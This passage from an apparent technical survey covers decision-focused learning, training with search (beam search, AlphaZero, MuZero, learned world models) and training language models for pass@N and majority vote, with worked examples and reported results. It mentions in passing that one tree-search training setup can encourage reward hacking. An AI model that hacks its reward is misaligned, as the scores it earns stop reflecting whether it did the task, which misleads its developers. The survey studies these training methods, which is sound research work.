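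A small invented case shows where the extra data go. Suppose the variable road costs x more than the fixed road on average, where x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The model predicts a difference of x − θ, so it is exactly right at θ = 0, and the planner takes the variable road whenever x is below θ. Four noisy days give these data:

| x | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
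| Observed difference in cost | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Least squares compares the averages of the two rows, 0 and 0.1, and sets θ = −0.1. Decision-focused training looks for the threshold that would have worked best on these four days. Taking the variable road only on the first day saves 0.9, adding the second reduces the saving to 0.6, and adding more days reduces it further. Every θ between −0.6 and −0.2 therefore minimizes the training loss, and training could return any of them. The regret on new days is θ²/4, which is 0.0025 for least squares and between 0.01 and 0.09 for decision-focused training.

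The decision loss discards information. If the observed difference on the last day had been 0.5 instead of 0.9, least squares would have given θ = 0 exactly, but the decision-focused range would have stayed the same, because the size of a cost far from the threshold can't change the best decision on that day. That size still helps to estimate θ if the model has the right form.

Four days of data are weak evidence, since another sample could favour the other method. Hu and colleagues simulated a similar problem 500 times at each of several sample sizes n, from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell in proportion to n^(−1.02) for two-stage training and n^(−0.669) for decision-focused training, almost exactly as the theory predicts for α = 1.

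### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Hu and colleagues' theorems concern linear costs. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared the methods for nonlinear costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With nonlinear costs, the mean of the uncertain quantity is usually not enough, so the model has to describe the whole distribution. Two-stage training fits this distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Decision-focused training chooses the parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest cost on the observed data.

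A bakery must decide how many loaves to bake. Each unsold loaf costs 1 and each loaf of unmet demand costs 3, so the best number is the 75th percentile of demand, which is enough on three days out of four. The baker assumes demand follows an exponential distribution, where small values are the most common and large ones form a long tail. Its only parameter is the mean, and its 75th percentile is always 1.386 times the mean.

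If demand really is exponential with a mean of 100, the best order is 138.6 loaves, and both methods approach it as data accumulate. Two-stage training estimates the mean and multiplies it by 1.386. Decision-focused training adjusts the mean until the order matches the 75th percentile of observed demand. The second estimate is noisier because it depends mostly on the few observations near that percentile.

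Now suppose demand is really spread evenly between 90 and 110. The mean is still 100, so two-stage training still orders about 139 loaves and wastes almost 39 a day, however much data it has. Decision-focused training settles on a mean of about 76. This is a bad forecast, but it produces the best order, 105. With 100 days of data, the average regrets (from standard large-sample formulas) are:

| True demand | Lowest possible daily cost | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret |
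| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, mean 100 | 138.6 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Uniform, 90 to 110 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 0.08 |

In this example, decision-focused training adds only about half a unit to a cost of 139 when the model is right, whereas two-stage training multiplies the cost by five when the model is badly wrong.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove the general version of the first row. If the model family contains the truth, then with enough data the regret of decision-focused training *stochastically dominates* that of two-stage training. This means that for every threshold t, two-stage training is no more likely than decision-focused training to have a regret above t, which is a stronger result than having no higher regret on average. In the bakery example, both regrets behave like the square of the same normally distributed quantity, multiplied by 0.96 for two-stage training and by 1.50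 for decision-focused training.

Their proof starts from the fact that a smooth cost is almost flat near its minimum. If θ₀ is the true parameter and θ̂ the estimate, the regret is approximately

½(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ₀)

where H is the curvature of the expected cost. Both methods have the same H, so they differ only in how widely θ̂ scatters around θ₀. According to the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, maximum likelihood has the smallest scatter possible in large samples. A wider scatter makes large values of the quadratic expression more likely, which gives the dominance.

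When the model family doesn't contain the true distribution, decision-focused training converges to the parameters with the lowest expected decision loss in the family. Maximum likelihood converges to the distribution in the family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may lead to equally good decisions but not better ones. The theorem therefore shows only that decision-focused training will be no worse in the limit.

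Elmachtoub and colleagues include a third method, *sample average approximation*, which uses no model and picks the decision that would have cost the least on past data. It performs worst of the three when the other methods' model is right and best when that model is wrong. In the bakery example, it makes the same decision as decision-focused training because the exponential model can produce any order quantity. The comparison extends to problems with constraints, and the results for the two model-based methods extend to decisions that depend on features.

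The information that the decision loss discards can harm a model that is too simple. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (Tan and Frazier, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts clicks to choose between two advertisements. Suppose some users click more than others on everything. This doesn't change which advertisement is better for a given user, but it affects the squared error, so a limited model may use its capacity to describe the users and neglect the difference between the advertisements. Tan and Frazier instead train on pairs of similar users who saw different advertisements, with a smooth penalty for predicting the wrong winner. They prove that the regret approaches the best available in the model class when the data contain the outcomes of both choices, which advertising data usually don't.

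### Models that are slightly wrong

In the 2023 result, the ranking of the two methods switches as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. Hardly any model is exactly right, so taken literally the result would favour decision-focused training almost everywhere once there is enough data. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) removes this abrupt switch by comparing the methods at a finite sample size. It measures misspecification mainly by the difference in expected cost between the decisions that the two methods would reach with unlimited data. When this difference is large, decision-focused training is less likely than two-stage training to have a large regret. When it is close to zero and the model family nearly contains the truth, two-stage training can keep its advantage.

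*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) ranks the methods by comparing model misspecification with sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n. If the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, two-stage training has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest, with decision-focused training in between. If the misspecification is much larger, the order reverses. When the two are of similar size, two-stage training has the least variance and the most bias, and which method has the lowest regret depends on the problem.

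In the bakery example, suppose demand is so nearly exponential that two-stage training ends up 4.5 loaves away from the best order, which adds about 0.1 to the daily cost. After n days, the regret is roughly 0.1 + 96/n for two-stage training and 150/n for decision-focused training. Two-stage training is better for about the first 540 days and worse afterwards. With a hundred times as much data, an error of less than half a loaf would be enough to make decision-focused training better.

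The kind of misspecification matters as well as the amount. Lan and colleagues show that some departures from the model have a negligible effect on the decision, including small ones that the model can imitate by adjusting its parameters. If demand isn't exponential but its 75th percentile is still 1.386 times its mean, the two-stage order is still right. A statistical test might reject the exponential model in this case, but that would be no reason to change the training method.

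### Rare but large regrets

All these results concern average regret or compare whole distributions of it. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) train directly on the tail, using the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which at the 90% level is the average regret in the worst 10% of cases. Their method, RESTRO, computes the usual gradient for each training example and gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses. With SPO+ as the loss, they prove a generalisation bound in which the allowance for sampling error is divided by the size of the tail. For the worst 10%, the allowance is ten times as large, so about a hundred times as many examples are needed to offset this. In their experiments, RESTRO substantially reduced tail regret when some options had much heavier tails than others. However, users don't always want low tail regret. In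 one of the paper's examples, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. The tail regret is 25 minutes for A, because B would have been 25 minutes faster one time in ten, and only 10 minutes for B. The criterion therefore selects B, although B is slower on average (36.5 minutes) and has the longer worst case. An ambulance service would presumably prefer A, and should minimise the tail of the travel time instead.

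### Large neural networks

The theorems don't establish which kind of training is better for large neural networks. The dominance result assumes a single best setting of the parameters and, in effect, no more parameters than decision variables. A large network has far more parameters than decision variables, and many parameter settings give identical outputs. Bounds that grow with the size of the model family, like the one for linear predictors, are also likely to be uninformative for large networks.

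It is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that a flexible network with plenty of data behaves more like the well-specified case, so decision-focused training has less to add. An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this. They compared least squares with SPO+ on up to 1,000 examples, using a 5 × 5 grid of roads whose expected costs were degree-five polynomials. With a linear model in the raw features, which was badly misspecified, SPO+ had the lower regret, though it was still high. Least squares had the lower regret both with the correct polynomial terms and with a flexible kernel model, and its regret with the kernel model was only slightly higher than with the correct polynomial. The kernel result is weaker evidence because SPO+ was so slow to train on this model that Hu and colleagues had to switch to a rougher optimisation method above 500 examples.

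This suggests that replacing a simple model with a more flexible one may help more than changing the loss. The argument for decision-focused training is stronger when the model has to stay small, when training data are too scarce for a flexible model to learn the true relationship, or when much of what the network could learn is irrelevant to the decision. Even a flexible network can make systematic errors after training on limited data. By Lan and colleagues' reasoning, those errors matter once they exceed the sampling noise. No formula gives this threshold for a large network, so a developer would have to train the model once for accuracy and once for decisions, then compare the regret on held-out data.

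## What did earlier systems trained with their own search show?

Researchers began training neural networks together with their search procedures well before today's language models existed. The early systems generated sentences, and later ones played board games and video games.

### Beam search in the training loop

A translation model writes one word at a time. At each step, *beam search* extends each of its K partial sentences with every possible next word and keeps the K best results, called the beam. With K = 1 it is called greedy search. Ordinary training gives the model the correct beginning of a sentence and raises the probability of the correct next word, without accounting for which partial sentences the search would keep. If the correct translation starts with an unlikely word, it may drop out of the beam early, and the search can't recover it even if the complete sentence would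 have scored highest.

Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, penalise exactly this event. Let s(y, t) be the model's score for the first t words of the correct sentence, and s(K, t) the score of the last candidate on the beam. The loss is

Σₜ Δₜ · (1 − s(y, t) + s(K, t))

where Δₜ is zero if the correct beginning leads the last candidate by at least 1, and positive otherwise. Suppose a beam of three holds candidates with scores of 7.1, 6.4 and 5.9, and the correct beginning scores 5.2. With Δₜ = 1 the loss is 1.7. Gradient descent raises the score of the correct beginning and lowers that of the third candidate, and the search restarts from the correct beginning. The two leading candidates cause no loss at this point, because the correct sentence has to come first only at the final word.

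Wiseman and Rush tried several training beams on a task in which the model puts shuffled words back in order. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct sentence:

| Training | Greedy search | Beam of 5 | Beam of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26.1 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| Beam of 2 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| Beam of 6 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Beam of 11 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 34.9 |

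The model trained with a beam of 2 is the best at greedy search and the worst with a beam of 10. The reverse is true of the model trained with a beam of 11, much like the language models in the first section that improved at pass@64 and got worse at pass@1.

On German-to-English translation with a beam of 5, the new loss raised BLEU from 24.0 to 26.4. But with a training beam of 6, the system processed words at about a ninth of the ordinary speed, and it did not learn at all without ordinary training first.

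Wiseman and Rush still made hard choices during the search. Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training*, replaced those choices with weighted averages so gradients could flow through the whole search. In the basic version, a candidate's weight is proportional to exp(α · score). With α = 1, scores of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.40 give weights of 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27. With α = 100, the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, which is close to a hard choice. Goyal and colleagues started with a small α and raised it during training.

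With a beam of 3, training through the beam raised accuracy at labelling the grammatical role of words from 82.4% to 85.8%. On a second task, finding names in German text, the ordinary model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) fell from 54.9 with greedy search to 51.3 with beam search. Training through the beam raised the beam-search score to 56.2. A margin loss, which compares the correct answer with the best rival on the beam, gave only 46.0. Goyal and colleagues explain that training can reduce such a loss by making the search worse, so that the beam misses strong rivals.

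Language models now mostly sample their answers, and reinforcement learning trains them on answers they generated themselves. This removes part of the mismatch that beam-search training addressed, without differentiating through a search.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

*Expert iteration* trains a fast neural network to imitate a slow tree search, then uses the network to guide the next search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the method for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. DeepMind independently built the same method into AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and used no human games.

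The search in both is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which plays out many imagined continuations from the current position and spends more of them on moves that look good. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, one cycle of AlphaGo Zero works as follows:

1. The network looks at the board and outputs a probability p for each move, together with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
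2. The search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a new position. Q is the average value of the positions found through that move so far, and U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts earlier visits. The network evaluates the new position, and the search updates the averages along the path.
3. The visit counts become a second set of move probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from π.
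4. The game ends with a result z of 1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the search finds that the second move leads to better positions, it might visit the three moves 240, 1,200 and 160 times, so π = (0.15, 0.75, 0.10). Training then pushes the network's probability for the second move from 0.3 towards 0.75. In the next cycle, the search gives this move more weight from the start and can spend more simulations on the replies to it.

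In the notation of the first section, each cycle trains the policy to imitate T(π) and then applies T again to the improved policy. The loss measures how closely the policy imitates the search, not how strong it would make the next search. The method therefore relies on the assumption that a policy that imitates the search well will also guide it well.

The choice of training target affects how well this works. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move that the search chose and another on the proportion of visits that the search gave each move. Both mispredicted the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games between them. Confusing two moves does little harm when the search visits them almost equally, and the visit proportions show which moves those are. Squared error was a poor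 guide to regret in the knapsack example for the same reason.

A network trained in this way helped the search far more than extra simulations did. The guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Running the network halved the search speed, but doubling the unguided search's simulations let it win only 56% of games against the undoubled version. After further cycles, the program won 75% of its games against MoHex, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move.

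*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### Learning a model to plan with

AlphaZero's search could use the exact rules of the game. A robot has no such rules, so it must learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action. The standard approach is two-stage training, with a planner instead of the optimiser.

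Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a world model can predict well and still lead a controller to perform badly. They changed only the last layer of a model for balancing a pole on a cart, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller perform worse without reducing the likelihood of the data under the model. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood of the test data slightly improved. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But across 1,000 pole-balancing models, reward also had no clear relationship with likelihood on data covering the whole range of situations. Giving more weight to situations near an expert's path helped when data were scarce, but that requires knowing a good path in advance.

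*Value-aware model learning* instead penalises a prediction error according to its effect on expected future reward. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state s′, P its true probability and P̂ the predicted one. For one state and action, the loss is

(Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) · V(s′))², summed over s′ before squaring

Suppose three possible next states have values of 10, 10 and 0 and true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that predicts (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) has the wrong probabilities for the first two states but still gives the correct expected value of 8, so its loss is zero. A model that predicts (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is much closer to the true probabilities, but its expected value is 7 and its loss is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the aim as a model that should be wrong only in ways that don't affect value.

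However, the agent doesn't know V in advance. According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Farahmand and colleagues first guarded against the worst case over a family of value functions. A later version uses the agent's current estimate of V and alternates between improving the estimate and improving the model. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues instead trained the world model and the policy on a shared objective, a lower bound on the expected reward.

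MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, applied a similar idea on a large scale. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only the reward, value and policy, which are the three things its search uses. One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which does not have to resemble the original. A second predicts the next hidden state and reward for an imagined action, and a third predicts a policy and a value from the hidden state. Training runs five successive actions from a real game through the model and adds up the errors in the three predictions at every step. The policy target is again the search's visit counts.

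MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it beat the best earlier general method in 42 of 57 Atari games. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that losses of the type MuZero uses, as normally used, don't always recover the right model when outcomes are random. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and training compares a sampled prediction with a sampled outcome. A perfect model has an average squared error of 50, because the two samples differ by 10 half the time. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an error of 25, so minimizing the loss favors this wrong model.

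### Evaluating unfamiliar policies

A planner looks for policies better than the current one, so its model has to evaluate behaviour that is rare in the training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's models do this in pole balancing, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards that trained models predicted for action sequences with the rewards those sequences produced.

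MuZero's predictions for its own policy were accurate a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences it was unlikely to choose. In pole balancing and lunar landing, models from early in training gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later. A longer search won't find a better policy if the model's estimates don't rank it higher.

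He et al. then ran MCTS without the policy's guidance, giving every move the same starting probability. This unguided search worked with the environment's exact rules, but with the learned model it did much worse in pole balancing and failed completely in the other two games. The policy's guidance therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search near actions whose consequences the model predicts well. The test replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, which isolates the model's errors but makes the planner weaker than the full system.

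These results fit MuZero's success at Go, where searches using the learned model worked as well as searches using the real rules, even with up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The policy still guided those searches, which kept them closer to the kind of play seen in training.

### Keeping the search or removing it

Since MuZero's policy learns to imitate its search, a developer could remove the search after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured the cost of doing so on eight tasks. In the table, an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero 100%:

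| Use of the full tree search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| None (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training, none afterwards | 90.3% |
| In training and at evaluation | 100% |

Most of the benefit of training with search remained when the systems were evaluated without it, although the Acrobot swinging task and Go still needed search. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. This is a large gap, since a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. Search can work out the consequences of a particular position, which a single pass through the network may be unable to do.

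A system that keeps the search is often stronger than a distilled policy, but the advantage depends on how the search uses the network. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. Breadth-first search gives unlikely moves as much attention as likely ones, and the value network was unreliable for moves the policy rarely made. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, checking all five possible moves and taking the one with the highest estimated value was substantially worse than following the policy with no search.

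### Tree search in language-model training

Developers have applied both parts of expert iteration to language models. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), they commonly use MCTS to generate good chains of reasoning, then fine-tune the policy or a reward model on them. Newer methods use tree search during reinforcement learning. *DeepSearch* (2025) does so with MCTS and verifiable rewards, and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) combines tree search with policy-gradient training.

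*TreeRL* (2025) explains why the method used for Go doesn't transfer directly to language models. Classical MCTS can be less efficient than sampling independent answers. Training on trees from an older policy also creates a mismatch with what the current policy writes and can encourage reward hacking. TreeRL therefore builds new trees with the current policy and uses them to reward individual steps as well as final answers.

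The tree makes those step rewards possible because several answers share each beginning. Suppose three of the four answers that follow a step are correct, a success rate of 0.75, and the reasoning then splits into two branches with two answers each. If both answers on the first branch are correct and one on the second is, the first branch gains 0.25 for raising the rate to 1, and the second loses 0.25 for lowering it to 0.5. Independent answers would show which final results were correct but not where the reasoning went wrong. The trained model can still write its answer in one pass, so the tree serves mainly as a source of training data, like the search in the variant by Hamrick and colleagues that used no search at evaluation.

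## How is a language model trained for repeated sampling?

Sampling several independent answers is much simpler than tree search, simple enough to write as a formula and differentiate. The formulas work best for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known result or programming problems with unit tests. On these tasks the selector rarely makes a mistake, so best-of-N almost always succeeds when at least one of the N answers is correct, which is the condition for success under pass@N.

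### The gradient of pass@N

Let p be the policy's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows ∇p, the gradient of p with respect to the model's parameters. With N attempts the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chain rule gives

∇pass@N = N(1 − p)^(N−1) · ∇p

On any single problem, then, the gradient in pass@N training points in the same direction as in ordinary training, and only the problem's weight changes. The factor (1 − p)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case in which one more success matters.

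For N = 16, the weight is about 0.0005 at p = 0.5 and 11.8 at p = 0.02. A problem that the model solves half the time has almost no influence on training, because at least one of sixteen attempts will almost certainly succeed. The weight is 1 at about p = 0.17, so problems easier than that count for less than in ordinary training and harder ones count for more.

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the logarithm of a probability, which changes the weight. Relative to the usual gradient of log p, it becomes

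Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. This weight never exceeds 1, so it reduces the influence of easy problems without increasing that of hard ones. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive both weights in their Compute Aligned Training (CAT) and credit the supervised one to earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for pass@N when the objective also contains a KL penalty of strength β. Ordinary training would reach the same policy if β were divided by N(1 − p\*)^(N−1), where p\* is the success rate after training. With β = 0.5, for example, the best policy for single answers raises a success rate of 0.5 to 0.88 and one of 0.02 to 0.13. The best policy for pass@16 leaves the first rate at 0.50 and raises the second to 0.16.

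That calculation treats each problem separately. In a real network, all problems share the same parameters, so a training step that makes the model better at a hard problem can make it worse at an easy one. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this as the reason training for pass@N can lower pass@1.

### Estimating the gradient from a few answers

The weight depends on p, which has to be estimated from samples. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this estimate by drawing N answers and comparing the result of the whole group with the result when one answer is left out. The difference is that answer's *advantage*, the number by which the update multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable.

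If exactly one of four answers is correct, leaving it out turns success into failure, so its advantage is 1 and the others' advantages are 0. If two are correct, the group still succeeds without either one, so every advantage is 0. The estimate is right on average, but an update happens only when exactly one answer is correct. For N = 16 answers, each correct with probability p, the chance of this is 0.38 at p = 1/16, 0.24 at p = 0.02 and 0.0002 at p = 0.5.

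Tang and colleagues also try subtracting the group's average advantage from each answer's advantage, which gives 0.75 for the one correct answer in the example and −0.25 for each wrong one. This reduces the variance further but introduces a bias, because it optimises pass@(N−1) instead of pass@N. Groups with two or more correct answers still produce no update. Mahajan and colleagues keep a signal in such groups by choosing one correct answer at random and giving it the advantage 1 − m/N, where m is the number of correct answers. If two of five answers are correct, the chosen one gets 0.6. This estimate is also biased, but it improved their results on Sudoku puzzles.

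Ousherovitch and Tewari instead replace whether all the other answers fail with the probability that they do, (1 − p)^(N−1). If p is known, each answer's contribution has the same average as before, and its variance is no higher. The number of answers per problem can also differ from N, so a developer can train for pass@64 with four answers per problem.

However, four answers are too few to estimate a small p. Suppose p is 0.02 and one of the four answers happens to be correct. The estimate is then 0.25, and the weight for N = 16 is 0.21 instead of 11.8.

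A compromise is to draw somewhat more than N answers and average over all the groups of N among them. Walder and Karkhanis published an unbiased estimator of this kind in 2025, and *POPE* (2026) uses it in experiments on hard reasoning problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the target is pass@4. Each answer's score is the fraction of its groups of four that contain a correct answer. A correct answer therefore scores 1. A wrong answer belongs to 35 groups, 25 of which contain a correct answer, so it scores 0.71. Subtracting the average over all groups, 0.79, gives advantages of about +0.21 for correct answers and −0.07 for wrong ones, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 in ordinary training. The advantages are all zero only when all eight answers are wrong, so that every group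 fails, or when fewer than four are wrong, so that every group succeeds.

When rewards are graded, a model can be trained to maximize the best score among N answers. For this objective, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

### Different weights for right and wrong answers

Chow and colleagues start from the distribution of answers that best-of-N returns. Their training procedure takes a returned answer and gives it one of two weights, depending on whether it is correct. With f = 1 − p, the weights are

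correct: N·f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)

wrong: N·f / (1 − f)

For N = 16 and p = 0.02, these are about 43 and 784. At p = 0.5, they are 0.0005 and 16, although best-of-16 is then wrong only once in 65,536 times.

Adding the two terms gives N(1 − p)^(N−1)∇p, the same gradient as before. But at p = 0.02 the terms are about 591∇p and −579∇p, so a small sampling error in either can outweigh their sum.

Chow and colleagues say the second term pushes the model away from failed answers, so that it explores alternatives. But with the plus sign in their formula, the term makes failed answers slightly more probable and cancels most of the first term. Their explanation would fit if the sign were reversed. The gradient would then still point in the right direction, but it would be 3 times too long at p = 0.5 and 99 times too long at p = 0.02, which would emphasize hard problems even more.

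They also derive a version that learns only from correct answers, using the supervised weight given above, N·f^(N−1)(1 − f)/(1 − f^N). This version has only one term, so it avoids the cancellation.

### Majority vote

For majority vote, Ousherovitch and Tewari assume that the correct answer wins if it gets at least k of the N votes. The chance of this is a sum of binomial probabilities, and its derivative simplifies to

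N · C(N−1, k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1 − p)^(N−k)

where C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 of the other N − 1 votes. Apart from the factor N, this is the chance that exactly k − 1 of the other votes are correct, so that one more correct vote decides the result. That is most likely when the model's success rate is close to the share of votes needed to win. The exact peak is at p = (k − 1)/(N − 1).

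Suppose the most common wrong answer has a probability of 0.3. In sixteen votes it gets about 4.8 on average, and the method sets k = 5. The weights are then:

| Chance of success (p) | Pass@16, reinforcement learning | Pass@16, supervised | Majority vote of 16, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 11.8 | 0.86 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
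| 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.009 |

Pass@16 training concentrates on the problems that the model rarely solves, while majority-vote training nearly ignores them, because one more correct vote won't win when the model is right 2% of the time. A weak model could therefore get stuck. Ousherovitch and Tewari deal with this by estimating k from the answers drawn during training. Early on, the wrong answers tend to be scattered, so a few correct votes are enough to win, and the training weight peaks at a lower success rate that the model can reach. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, since dividing by the chance of winning makes the weight approach k as the success rate goes to zero.

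Tang and colleagues also apply their leave-one-out comparison to voting. A sampled answer has a nonzero advantage only if removing it could change the winner, so the model learns nothing from a group in which one answer leads by two or more votes.

The majority-vote weight is an approximation even when k is right. An answer can become more probable only if others become less probable, so the exact gradient has a term for every possible answer. CAT keeps only the term for the answer in question, which Ousherovitch and Tewari call the *diagonal approximation* because it uses only the diagonal of the matrix of derivatives. It is exact for pass@N, because the chance of at least one correct answer doesn't depend on how the failures are divided among the wrong answers, but that division does affect a majority vote. Ousherovitch and Tewari measured the error on 81 MATH problems with eight votes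 and found that the approximation made the gradient about 24% too large on average. They assumed that wrong answers lose probability in proportion to what they have, and their measurement doesn't include the further error from fixing k.

Their small experiment suggests that it helps to penalize the strongest wrong answers directly. They added a loss that lowers the scores of likely wrong tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With 64 votes, accuracy was 16.2% after ordinary training, 17.6% with the CAT weight, and 18.2% with the added loss and no CAT weight. The added loss slightly reduced single-answer accuracy, from 12.9% to 12.5%.

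### Results at the trained budget

Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH and tested it on up to 500 problems. The table compares ordinary training with training for the procedure in each row. The standard error of each score is about two percentage points.

| Training | Procedure | Ordinary | CAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | pass@4 | 29.6% | 30.5% |
| Supervised | pass@16 | 46.3% | 50.9% |
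| Supervised | pass@64 | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | pass@16 | 30.3% | 32.5% |
| Supervised | majority vote of 8 | 23.3% | 24.8% |
| Supervised | majority vote of 16 | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Supervised | majority vote of 64 | 23.9% | 24.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | majority vote of 4 | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | majority vote of 8 | 17.6% | 18.1% |

The supervised pass@64 result is the only large one. The model trained with reinforcement learning for pass@16 also reached 40.0% at pass@32, against 35.8% for ordinary training. The majority-vote gains are around one standard error or less, so they could easily be due to chance. They also depend on the choice of k. For 64 votes, the model did worse than ordinary training with a threshold of 25% and better with 40%.

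The way these experiments estimate p makes them harder to interpret. For supervised pass@N, the model learned to give only the final answer, whose probability is easy to compute. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that lead to it. In the reinforcement-learning experiments for pass@N, Ousherovitch and Tewari instead used the probability of the individual solution. A solution of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even on a problem that the model nearly always solves, and the weight they used is close to 1 for any tiny probability. The weight may therefore have barely distinguished easy problems from hard ones, so the rise from 35.8% to 40.0% is weak evidence for the formula.

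Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a model with two billion parameters. Using the true reward to select the best of 32 answers, their general best-of-N method raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%, and ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. For programming, they trained on one set of problems and tested on another, HumanEval. The version that learns only from correct answers raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain amounts to nine problems and the loss to three. They report similar trends for a 9B model. (They also trained with a learned verifier, which can make mistakes.)

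Sampling at a higher *temperature* makes unlikely tokens more probable, which gives more varied answers without further training. Chow and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@N rises with N. However, the trained model still beat the untrained one at each of the three temperatures they tried, with the largest gains at the higher ones.

### Larger models and noisy gradients

Most of these models are small by current standards. The strongest result for a larger one comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 70B for pass@8 on CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 competitive programming problems. They then tested it on new CodeContests problems and on the hard part of another benchmark, TACO:

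| Test set | Training objective | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | average reward | 26.2% | 35.1% |
| CodeContests | pass@8 | 20.6% | 41.7% |
| TACO, hard | average reward | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| TACO, hard | pass@8 | 7.8% | 14.4% |

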